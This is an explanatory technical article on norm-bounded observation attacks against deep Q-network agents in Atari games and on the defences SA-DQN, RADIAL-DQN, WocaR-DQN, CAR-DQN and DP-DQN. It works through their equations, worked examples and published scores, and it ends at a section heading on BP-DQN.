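# DP-DQN and related defences against norm-bounded observation attacks on reinforcement learning agents, and the attacks they do not cover

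## What an observation attack is, and what a norm bound allows

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A trained agent chooses its actions from its observations, such as camera images, position readings or the pixels of a video game. An observation attack, also known as a state perturbation, changes what a trained agent observes but not the true state of the environment. The agent then takes an action suited to a different situation. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists observations as one of five targets for an attacker, along with the environment, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Most defences against observation attacks assume that the false observation differs from the true one by no more than a fixed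 amount, measured with a mathematical norm.

DP-DQN stands for "Diffusion-Assisted Pessimistic DQN". *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) presents this defence, which is built around a diffusion model that cleans images. It is unrelated to differential privacy, the more common meaning of "DP" in machine learning, which limits what an algorithm's output can reveal about any one record in its data.

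### States, returns and Q-values

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. What makes it Markov is that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π assigns to each state an action, or probabilities over several actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards,

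G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

so that with γ = 0.99 a point scored a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored at once. The agent wants the policy with the highest expected return.

Q-learning gets at that policy by way of Q-values. Q*(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

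Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An agent that knew Q* would need no further planning, because it could look up its current state and take the action with the largest value.

A game screen has too many possible states for a lookup table, so a deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network instead. The network takes the state s as input and outputs a number Q(s, a) for each action a. During training, the agent stores its experience as transitions (s, a, r, s′), samples random batches of them, and adjusts the network to move Q(s, a) towards r + γ max_a′ Q′(s′, a′), where Q′ is an older copy of the network. The trained agent takes the action with the highest output, so when the two highest outputs are close, a small change to the input can change which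 action it takes.

Two Atari games, Pong and Freeway, recur in this research. In Pong, two paddles return a ball, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. In Freeway, the player steers a chicken across lanes of traffic and scores a point for each crossing. Sun and Zheng's undefended DQN averages 21 in Pong and 34 in Freeway. They point out that an agent that ignores the screen and always walks forward still scores about 21 in Freeway, so a score near 21 under attack may mean only that the agent has stopped responding to its observations.

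The network receives both games in greyscale. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses the set-up from the original DQN work, in which each frame is an 84 × 84 grid of brightness values between 0 and 1, and the input is the last four frames.

### A false observation with real consequences

At a given step, the attacker sees the true state s and shows the agent a false state s̃. The agent chooses its action a from π(· | s̃), but the environment moves from s, to a next state drawn from P(· | s, a). In Pong, for example, the agent moves its paddle to where the altered frame shows the ball and misses the real one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

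Ordinary sensor noise is a milder problem than an observation attack. In the usual model of an agent with imperfect sensors, the partially observable MDP, observation errors follow fixed probabilities. An attacker instead chooses each error after seeing the true state and, in the standard set-up, the agent's network.

Some restriction on s̃ is necessary, because an attacker who could show the agent anything could show it a blank screen for the whole game. Zhang and colleagues write B(s) for the set of observations that the attacker may substitute for s. The B(s) that a defence assumes is its threat set.

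Now hold the agent's policy fixed and look at the situation from the attacker's side. The attacker finds itself in state s and has a move to make, namely the choice of s̃ from B(s). The next state then follows with probability Σ_a π(a | s̃) P(s′ | s, a), and the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, −Σ_a π(a | s̃) R(s, a). These are the ingredients of an MDP. The agent, being fixed, has become part of the attacker's environment. It follows that a best attack exists in the same sense in which a best policy exists, and that any reinforcement learning algorithm can go looking for it. Zhang and colleagues give the matching Bellman equation for the value left to the agent under the strongest attack:

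V(s) = min_{s̃ ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a | s̃) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side provably converges to that value. All of this assumes that the agent's policy is fixed. If the agent retrains in response to the attack, the agent and attacker are playing a two-player game, and the single-player argument no longer applies.

A toy example from the same work shows how much return an attacker can remove. It has three states and two actions, and in each state one action earns a point and the other earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the best policy earns a point at every step, for a return of 100. If the attacker can show any state as any other, the same policy earns 0, because the attacker can always display a state that calls for the wrong action. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability earns 50 on average, with or without the attacker.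 An agent that ignores its observations is immune to these attacks but usually mediocre, like the Freeway agent that only walks forward.

Attacks on agents also differ from attacks on image classifiers because an agent's errors change its later inputs. In a video game, for example, a misplaced paddle changes every later frame. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbations as compounding along the agent's trajectory, so that an overly aggressive attack during training can make a task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from.

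### One frame, measured two ways

For most defences, the threat set is a norm ball, which contains all observations within distance ε of the true one, where ε is the attack budget. Which observations the ball contains depends on the distance used. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel, so an L∞ ball lets the attacker alter every pixel at once, each by at most ε. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so an L2 ball lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

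An 84 × 84 frame has 7,056 pixels. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel by 15/255, which is fifteen steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The change has an L∞ norm of 15/255, about 0.059, and an L2 norm of √7056 × 15/255 ≈ 4.94. It looks like a faint haze or grain over the picture.

A different change erases an object that fills a 10 × 10 patch by painting it over with background, leaving the rest of the frame alone. If the object differs from its background by 0.5 in brightness, the L2 length of the change is √(100 × 0.5²) = 5, almost the same as that of the grain. But its L∞ size is 0.5, which is 8.5 times the budget of 15/255.

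An L∞ defender with a budget of 15/255 therefore assumes that the erasure can't happen. Even a perfect attacker within that budget can't erase the object, because darkening it by 15/255 and brightening the background by the same amount still leaves a contrast of at least 0.38. An L2 defender with a radius of 5 has to handle both the grain and the erasure. Under the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes, the order reverses, and the grain measures 415 while the erasure measures only 50. So a small norm guarantees only that the change is small by that measure, and does not by itself guarantee that the picture still shows the same situation.

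In 2017, Huang and colleagues compared attacks under three norms, matching the budgets to make the comparison fair. For an input with d values, an L∞ limit of ε corresponded to an L2 length of ε√d and an L1 total of εd. At equal ε, the L1 attacks reduced the agents' performance the most. In one Pong frame, the best change they found under the L1 budget was to draw a fake ball lower than the real one, and the agent missed.

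### MinBest, PGD and PA-AD

Three attacks appear in nearly every test of a defence. The oldest comes from Huang and colleagues, and later authors call it MinBest because it minimises the probability of the agent's best action. A DQN has no action probabilities, and its choice of the top-ranked action gives no useful gradient because almost every tiny change to the input leaves that choice the same. The attacker therefore converts the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, computes how each pixel affects the probability of the preferred action, and changes every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers it. This single step is the fast gradient sign method. If the network were a linear function w·x, the step would be the best one available in an L∞ ball and would shift the output by ε Σ|wᵢ|, which can be large because it adds up small effects from thousands of pixels. Random noise of the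 same size shifts the output less because the effects of different pixels mostly cancel. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found gradient-based changes orders of magnitude more effective than random noise in Pong.

In many of Huang and colleagues' tests, a budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level, so rounding the frame to 8 bits removes it. An attacker would have to insert the change between the preprocessing and the network, and could not deliver it by controlling the screen or the camera. The result is therefore good evidence that the network is fragile, but weaker evidence about attacks in practice. The Atari tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Sun and Zheng start at 1/255, which is one full brightness level.

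Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps where MinBest takes one. After each step the attacker projects the image back into the ball, which for L∞ means clipping every pixel to within ε of its true value. Zhang and colleagues recommend minimising Q(s, π(s̃)), the value in the true state s of the action the agent chooses when it sees the false observation s̃. An earlier version of the attack evaluated Q at s̃, which was a mistake because the attack does not change the true state, and the corrected version worked better. Sun and Zheng use the corrected objective with ten steps. If the Q-values are badly learned, or their gradients give no useful direction, PGD fails and a weak agent can appear robust.

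Both attacks treat each frame separately, disrupting the current action as much as they can without considering what happens later in the game. PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), introduced by Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, plans ahead by solving the attacker's MDP described above. (These are not the Sun and Zheng behind DP-DQN.) Solving that MDP directly is hard because each of the attacker's moves is an entire image, so PA-AD splits the job in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning on the negative of the agent's reward, looks at the true state and picks the action to trick the agent into taking. In Atari, this leaves the director at most 18 actions to choose from. An "actor", which involves no learning, then searches the ball for an observation that makes the agent prefer that action by the widest margin. The paper proves that an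 optimal director, paired with this actor, gives an optimal attack for any budget.

The scores for an undefended DQN, averaged over 1,000 games, also cover two other attacks. One is a gradient search for the action with the lowest Q-value, which has a similar aim to PGD. The other, SA-RL, tries to learn the whole false image by reinforcement learning.

| Game | Budget ε (L∞) | No attack | Random noise | MinBest | Lowest-Q search | SA-RL | PA-AD |
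|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |

Random noise has no effect, but PA-AD makes the agent lose every point in Pong with a budget of a twentieth of a brightness level. SA-RL has almost no effect either, although its formulation is also optimal in theory, because it failed to learn a good attack on images in the training time allowed. PA-AD can have the same problem to a lesser degree, since the theorem assumes an exact actor and a fully trained director. A test against PA-AD therefore shows only that a defence withstands the trained copy used. When Sun and Zheng attacked their own undefended DQN in Pong at 1/255, MinBest and PGD drove its score to −21 and PA-AD only to −18.2. They ran ten games per setting, so the gap is weak evidence by itself, but it shows that the theoretically strongest attack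 need not be the strongest in a given experiment.

### Proofs and scores

A certificate is a proof, for a given agent and threat set, that no allowed attack changes the action or lowers the return below a stated value. The only evidence for an empirical defence is its scores against the attacks that people have tried. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) divides the literature in the same way.

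Agents with and without a proven guarantee can score the same under attack. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of SA-DQN, a DQN with a training penalty for actions that an allowed change to the observation could overturn, and tested both in Pong with an L∞ budget of 1/255. Both scored a perfect 21 under ten-step PGD. The researchers also computed the share of each agent's actions that they could prove no attack within the budget would change, which was 0.0 for one version and 1.000 for the other. The first agent may still be safe, since a method of proof can fail on a safe agent, but its 21 shows only that it withstood PGD, and a stronger attack might lower the score. If no allowed change can alter any action during a game, the game runs exactly as it would without the attacker, so the second agent's score doesn't depend on how good the attack is.

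The measured robustness of an empirical defence therefore depends heavily on who attacked it and how. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark, reports from earlier work on defences that apparent robustness can depend strongly on the evaluation protocol, and concludes that evaluators should use adaptive attacks, which are designed against the whole defended system. If a defence puts an image cleaner in front of the Q-network, an attack computed on the Q-network alone is not adaptive, because it ignores the cleaner. The cleaner may remove changes that a better-informed attacker would have shaped to survive it.

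For every defence, we therefore need to know which changes it assumes and what has been shown about them. For the second SA-DQN agent in Pong, the assumed changes are at most 1/255 per pixel, and Zhang and colleagues proved that these do not alter its actions. The proof does not cover painting over the 10 × 10 patch, which changes each of a hundred pixels by more than 127 times that amount.

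## SA-DQN and its successors, trained with bounds on the network's output

Zhang and colleagues developed SA-DQN ("SA" stands for "state-adversarial") to get a Pong agent whose every action they could certify. At each training step, they calculated how far the Q-values could move while the observation stayed inside the norm ball, and penalised the network wherever that range allowed the agent to change its action. SA-DQN's successors RADIAL-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN each change what the training penalises.

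### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang and colleagues define a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) as an ordinary MDP together with the attacker's set B(s). The Bellman equation from the previous section gives the best attack on a fixed policy. Choosing the policy is harder, because the attacker sees the policy before planning its false observations.

An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every starting state at once, and that policy needs no randomness. In an SA-MDP neither of these has to be true. The counterexample is the three-state toy problem from the previous section. Its two actions are to stay in the current state or to move on to the next one in a cycle. Moving on earns a point in state 1, while staying earns a point in states 2 and 3, and the attacker can display any state as any other. With γ = 0.99, the returns under the strongest attack are:

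| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Any other policy without randomness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that was best from every starting state would have to match the 100 that "always stay" earns from states 2 and 3, and also earn something from state 1, which requires sometimes moving on. But the attacker can then show the agent the same observation when it is really in state 2, where moving on loses a point. Any gain from state 1 therefore reduces what the agent earns from states 2 and 3.

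The result rules out a policy that is best from every starting state, but a designer who knows how often the game starts in each state can still look for the policy with the best average. If all three starts are equally likely, "always stay" averages about 67 and the coin flip averages 50. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later work could use another definition of optimality, or policies that depend on past observations.

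They also proved a limit on how much an attacker can take from any given policy:

max_s [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · max |R|

Here V is the policy's value without an attack, and Ṽ is its value under the strongest attack. D_TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the action probabilities differ between the true and the false observation. So an agent whose action probabilities stay almost the same across the ball cannot lose much value to an attack.

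The limit is very loose, though. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802, while no attack could lower the return by more than 200. A DQN always takes its top-ranked action, so D_TV is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. The theorem is therefore informative for a DQN only if no allowed observation changes any action. It gives a reason to aim for that, but no useful limit on how much one changed action could lower the return.

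### What SA-DQN penalises

SA-DQN adds this term to the usual DQN loss:

R(θ) = Σ_s max{ max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} max_{a ≠ a*} [Q_θ(ŝ, a) − Q_θ(ŝ, a*)], −c }

The weights of the network are θ, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value at the true state s. The term in square brackets is the lead in Q-value of another action a over a* when the agent sees ŝ. The two inner maxima select the observation and action for which this lead is largest. The result is positive if another action has a higher Q-value than a* somewhere in the ball, and negative if a* has the highest Q-value throughout. The penalty grows with the size of a positive lead. Once a* leads by at least c everywhere in the ball, the small constant c keeps the penalty from falling any further.

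Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 6 million frames. They left the penalty out for the first 1.5 million, then gradually raised the budget from 0 to 1/255 over the next 4 million and held it there to the end. An alternative, training an ordinary DQN on attacked frames, worked badly. With half the training frames attacked, the agent averaged 10.1 in Pong without an attack and −21 under PGD.

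The penalty depends on the worst observation in the ball, which is hard to find. One version of SA-DQN searches for it with PGD, which may miss it and so make the penalty too small. The other version uses a convex relaxation of the network, which replaces each non-linear step with simpler constraints that are guaranteed to contain the true values. This gives an upper limit on how much any other action's value can exceed that of the agent's original choice. If training pushes the limit below zero, the true difference is below zero as well. The fully certified Pong agent from the previous section was trained with this second version.

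### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates such limits with the least computation. It starts with a range of xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε for every pixel and carries the ranges through the network one layer at a time. A linear layer Wx + b moves the centre of the ranges to Wx + b and gives each output a half-width equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights leading into it. Later layers use the incoming half-widths in place of ε. The usual non-linear step, max(0, z), never decreases as z increases, so IBP only needs to apply it to both ends of each range. The last layer yields a lower and an upper limit for each Q-value. The true Q-values cannot fall outside these limits, but the limits can be much too wide.

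Take an input with only two numbers, x = (0.5, 0.5), a budget of ε = 0.1, and two actions:

Q₁ = x₁ + x₂
Q₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 0.7

Without an attack, Q₁ is 1.0 and Q₂ is 0.7, so the agent takes action 1. The attacker can move each input anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. That puts Q₁ in [0.8, 1.2] and Q₂ in [0.5, 0.9]. The intervals overlap, so on this evidence the attacker might be able to switch the action.

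In fact it can't. To bring Q₁ down to 0.8 the attacker needs x₁ = 0.4, and to bring Q₂ up to 0.9 it needs x₁ = 0.6. Subtracting before taking the range removes the problem, because x₁ cancels:

Q₁ − Q₂ = 2x₂ − 0.7

This lies in [0.1, 0.5], so action 1 has the highest Q-value everywhere in the ball, but the separate intervals are too loose to show it. In a deep network, the same kind of error builds up from layer to layer because IBP treats the inputs to each neuron as if they could vary independently.

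Zhang and colleagues judged the bounds from plain IBP too loose and cited reports that training with it is unstable. They added a backward pass to IBP, which expresses the output as a linear function of earlier layers so that shared terms can cancel, and they bounded the difference Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) directly. The extra computation raised training time to about 50 hours on one graphics card, compared with 15 for an ordinary DQN.

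With perturbations of up to 1/255, the version trained with the relaxation scored 30.0 in Freeway both with and without PGD, and every action was certified. The version trained with PGD scored higher without an attack, at 33.9, but dropped to 23.7 under attack. In BankHeist, the relaxation version scored about 1,235 without an attack and 1,232 under PGD, with 98.4% of its actions certified. In RoadRunner, it scored around 44,700 both with and without PGD, although only 47.5% of its actions were certified.

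### RADIAL-DQN

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, went back to plain IBP and its separate intervals. Their method, RADIAL, minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss, κL_DQN + (1−κ)L_adv. For a DQN, the version that worked best was:

L_adv = E[ Σ_y Q_diff(s, y) · Ovl(s, y, ε) ]

Q_diff(s, y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y))

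Ovl(s, y, ε) = max(0, Q̄(s, y, ε) − Q̲(s, a, ε) + ½ Q_diff(s, y))

In these formulas, a is the action taken, y runs over the other actions, and Q̄ and Q̲ are the upper and lower IBP limits. Ovl measures how far y's interval reaches into a's, plus a safety margin of half the normal gap between their Q-values. Q_diff weights that overlap by how much worse y is than a. If two actions are about equally good, an attacker gains little by swapping them, so the loss penalises their overlap very little.

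In the two-number example, Q_diff is 0.3. The intervals overlap by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and the margin adds 0.15, so the penalty is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. RADIAL therefore penalises this network even though no attack can change its action. An exact bound on the difference would put the rival action's lead at −0.1, and SA-DQN training would not push it lower for any c up to 0.1. RADIAL trains the network so that interval bounds can show it is safe, which is a stricter requirement than being safe. These bounds are quick to compute, which also shortens training. A full RADIAL-DQN run took 17 hours on hardware where SA-DQN took 35. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) builds its training scheme on RADIAL-DQN.

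Oikarinen and colleagues trained all the agents below for a budget of 1/255 and then attacked some of them with larger budgets. The scores are averages over 20 games.

| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 | Greedy worst case, 1/255 | Certified actions, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.75 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% |
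| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.05 | 27.65 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 33.25 | 99.8% |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 1,197 | 97.6% |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 | 1,345 | 98.1% |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 0 | 60.2% |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 | 99.4% |

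RADIAL-DQN matches or beats SA-DQN in every attacked column. The PGD attack used here is a weak test because it tries to move the agent off its preferred action without searching for a worse one, which may be why RADIAL-DQN's score in Freeway rose slightly under attack. An undefended agent trained with A3C, a standard algorithm that learns action probabilities directly, still scored a perfect 21 in Pong under PGD at 3/255, but it scored −21 in the greedy worst-case test at 1/255.

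### From certified actions to a certified return

The last column of the table is the certified action rate, the share of actions in the test games that are proven not to change under any attack within the budget. A DQN's action a* at state s is certified if the upper bound on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) is zero or less for every other action a. An uncertified action may still be safe from every attack within the budget, because the bound can be too loose to prove it, as in the two-number example.

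If every action in a game is certified, the score is certified too, but we can infer little about the score from a lower rate. If 98.4% of the actions in a 1,000-step game are certified, the attacker might be able to change the action at the other 16 steps. One changed action can take the game into states that the original run never visited, where the certificates from that run don't apply. To find the worst possible return, we would have to play out every combination of actions at the uncertified steps. With m possible actions at each of n uncertified steps, there are mⁿ combinations, so two actions at each of 16 steps would require 65,536 games. The number would be higher if the new paths had more uncertified steps.

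Oikarinen and colleagues proposed the greedy worst-case reward, which estimates an agent's reward under the worst attack using only one run per game. At each step, they make the agent take the action with the lowest Q-value among those that the IBP bounds cannot rule out. The estimate is not a proven bound. It can be too high, because the greedy choice can miss actions that lead to a worse result later, or too low, because loose bounds can admit actions that no attacker could cause. They compared it with an exhaustive search on a small Freeway task, in which the agent had to score its first point within 80 frames. The two agreed completely at three of the five attack budgets, and in 37 of 40 episodes at the other two.

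In RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under PGD and 0 in the greedy test, with 60.2% of its actions certified. Its true worst-case score could be anywhere between the two, but the PGD score alone would suggest that attacks barely affect the agent.

Even a rate of 100% covers only the games tested. Atari games start with random variation, and Zhang and colleagues note that nobody can check every possible start. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defense" because the training provides no certificate on unchecked data.

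The certificate also does not extend to a larger budget. In Pong, SA-DQN has a better certified rate than RADIAL-DQN at 1/255, but at 5/255 it loses almost every point while RADIAL-DQN loses none. The training may even make agents less robust to changes outside the norm ball. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found ordinary agents more robust than SA-trained and RADIAL agents to rotations and to changes in brightness and contrast.

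### WocaR-DQN

SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN train the agent to keep its action steady in each state, but they do not account for the consequences of a mistake there. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent walking home past a bomb. Two routes are equally good when nobody attacks, but one runs right beside the bomb, where a slight deviation is fatal, while the other leaves room for error. Steadier actions do not by themselves lead the agent to prefer the safer route.

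Their method, WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), estimates the return that would remain under the strongest attack:

Q̲(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) min_{a′ ∈ A_adv(s′)} Q̲(s′, a′)

The underlined Q here is a worst-case return, whereas in RADIAL it was the lower limit of an interval. A_adv(s′) contains every action that some observation in the ball around s′ would make the agent take. The equation is the ordinary Bellman equation with a minimum over A_adv(s′) in place of the maximum over all actions, so the attacker chooses among a handful of actions instead of all possible images. Liang and colleagues proved that applying the equation repeatedly converges to the exact worst-case value of a fixed policy, for any L_p ball.

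Nobody can calculate A_adv exactly for a large network, so the method uses output bounds to get a list of actions that is certain to include all of A_adv. In the two-number example, the overlapping intervals would put action 2 on the list, although no attack can produce it. Extra actions can only lower the minimum, so they can make the estimate too pessimistic but never too optimistic. A second network learns Q̲ from the same stored transitions as the agent, so the method doesn't require training an attacker or more interaction with the environment.

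The general training objective, which Liang and colleagues then adapted to DQN, adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

L = L_RL + κ_wst L_wst + κ_reg L_reg

L_wst = −(1/N) Σ_t Σ_a π(a | s_t) Q̲(s_t, a)

L_reg = (1/N) Σ_t w(s_t) · max_{s̃ ∈ B(s_t)} Dist(π(· | s_t), π(· | s̃))

The first term favours actions with a high worst-case value, which steers the agent away from the bomb. The second resembles SA-DQN's penalty, with a weight w(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a) that measures how much the choice of action matters. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

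At a budget of 3/255, over 50 games, their results were:

| Agent | Pong: PGD | Pong: MinBest | Pong: PA-AD | BankHeist: no attack | BankHeist: PGD | BankHeist: MinBest | BankHeist: PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.7 | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 20.8 | 19.7 | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

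The three defences perform about the same under PGD. They differ more under PA-AD, which plans ahead, and a defence that also plans ahead ought to do better there. Even so, WocaR-DQN loses 38% of its BankHeist score, and its one-point lead over SA-DQN in Pong is small compared with standard deviations of more than two points.

Scores also depend on who ran the test. RADIAL-DQN scored 1,348 in BankHeist under PGD at 3/255 in its own paper but 1,176 in this comparison. The second score and its standard deviation are identical to SA-DQN's, so one of the entries may be a copying error. Liang and colleagues report training times of 35 hours for SA-DQN, 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 18 for WocaR-DQN.

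### CAR-DQN

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) argues that in practice a defender mostly doesn't have to trade one state off against another, although the SA-MDP result seems to imply otherwise. Its key assumption is that a small change to the observation leaves the optimal action the same. Under that assumption, the paper proves that an optimal robust policy exists, needs no randomness, and coincides with the policy that is optimal without an attacker.

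If every observation in the ball around s has the same best action as s, an agent that acts correctly on whatever it observes will also act correctly in s. The three-state counterexample violates this assumption because the attacker can swap states that have opposite best actions.

It follows that an ordinary DQN is already aiming at the right policy, and the question becomes why it is so easy to fool. The paper's answer lies in how training measures error. The Bellman error at (s, a) is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and ordinary training lowers its average. Suppose a network is exact on 9,999 observations and off by 5 on one more. The average error is 0.0005, which looks excellent, but an attacker who can steer the agent to the one bad observation gets the full error of 5. CAR-DQN (Consistent Adversarial Robust DQN) therefore aims to minimise the largest error:

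‖T_B Q_θ − Q_θ‖_∞, where (T_B Q)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Training cannot do this directly, because the agent would need to know what would happen after action a if an altered frame were the true state of the game, and the game only moves on from real states. CAR-DQN minimises a substitute loss instead, and the paper reports top-tier performance across its benchmarks. A 2025 successor, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, extends the approach to PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains the policy directly.

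How much the theorem guarantees depends on the threat set. Its assumption is plausible for an L∞ budget of 1/255 in Pong, because moving the ball changes some pixels by far more than that. But an attacker with an L2 budget of 5 can erase a 10 × 10 object from the frame, and the best action may well depend on whether the object is there.

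## DP-DQN, diffusion-assisted pessimistic Q-learning step by step

DP-DQN uses the altered frame to generate several candidates for the true frame. It computes each action's value in every candidate and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. SA-DQN and its successors instead feed the altered frame straight into the Q-network and rely on training to keep the chosen action the same as it would be for the true frame.

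### The agent commits, the attacker replies

Sun and Zheng model the agent and the attacker as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before replying. The agent leads by fixing its policy π. For every true state s, the attacker then picks the false observation that makes π take the action with the lowest value in s:

ω_π(s) = argmin_{s̃ ∈ B(s)} Q(s, π(s̃))

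This order matches the standard set-up, in which the attacker knows the fixed agent.

A policy π* is a Stackelberg equilibrium if no other policy does better from any starting state, once the attacker has given its best reply to each:

V(s; π*, ω_π*) ≥ V(s; π, ω_π) for every state s and every policy π

That requires a single policy that is best from every starting state, and the three-state example in the previous section shows that such a policy may not exist. Sun and Zheng therefore use an approximate definition. They cite a 2023 theorem by He and colleagues, which implies that for any single starting state, some policy does best under attack. They call a policy an approximate equilibrium if its value from each starting state is within a fixed distance of the best value achievable from that state.

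The usual algorithms for Stackelberg games still don't apply. They solve a small game at the current true state, so both players have to know that state. Here only the attacker knows it. The agent sees s̃ and has to choose one action for all the true states that could have produced it.

### The pessimistic choice

Distance is the same in both directions. If the attacker can move the observation at most ε away from the true state, the true state lies at most ε away from the observation. An agent that knows ε can therefore take every state in the ball around s̃ as a candidate. The pessimistic, or maximin, choice is

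π(s̃) = argmax_a min_{s̄ ∈ B_ε(s̃)} Q(s̄, a)

For each action, the agent finds the candidate state in which that action has the lowest value. It then takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and two actions:

| Action | Value in A | Value in B | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 8 | −4 | 2 | −4 |
| Stay | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The pessimistic choice is "stay", although averaging would favour "up". If the true state were A with a fixed probability above 5/11, going up would be the better bet. But the attacker decides when to show this observation and can show it only when the true state is B. If the Q-values are right, staying gets the agent at least 1 in either state, but it gets only 2 in state A, where going up would have earned 8. Sun and Zheng mention maximising the average or the best case as alternatives that would balance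 robustness and efficiency differently.

The agent also guards against states that are further from the true state than the attacker's budget ε. Suppose a pixel has a true brightness of 100 and ε is 15 levels. If the attacker shows 115, the agent has to consider every value from 100 to 130, because the attacker could have changed any of them to 115. The worst state it considers can therefore be 2ε from the true one, and the agent may give up return to protect itself against that state.

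### Learning the values under attack

Sun and Zheng first build the rule into tabular Q-learning, in which the agent stores one number for each pair of state and action. At every step of training, the current table determines the agent's maximin policy π, and π determines the attacker's best reply ω_π. The agent sees the altered state, takes the maximin action (or sometimes a random one, to explore), and updates the entry for the true state:

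Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ Q(s′, π(ω_π(s′))) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate. The update uses the value of the action the agent will take in the next state s′ after the attacker has altered its observation. Ordinary Q-learning uses the value of the best action in s′, which an agent under attack might not choose.

This requires the agent to see true states during training, although it will not see them afterwards. SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN make the same assumption, but they choose actions from true states in training and from altered ones in testing. In Sun and Zheng's method, the agent uses the same rule to act on altered observations in both training and testing.

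Ordinary Q-learning converges because each round of updates brings any two tables of values closer together, but pessimistic updates can push them further apart, so the values may never settle. In Sun and Zheng's counterexample there are three states, every action leads to state 2, and the attacker can show any state as any other. The example compares two tables that differ by at most 10 in any entry. The maximin rule picks action 1 under the first table, which gives that action a value of 11 in state 2, and action 2 under the second, which gives that action a value of 0 there. After one update the tables differ by 11γ, which is more than 10 if γ is above 10/11.

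### BP-DQN, which narrows the candidates with history

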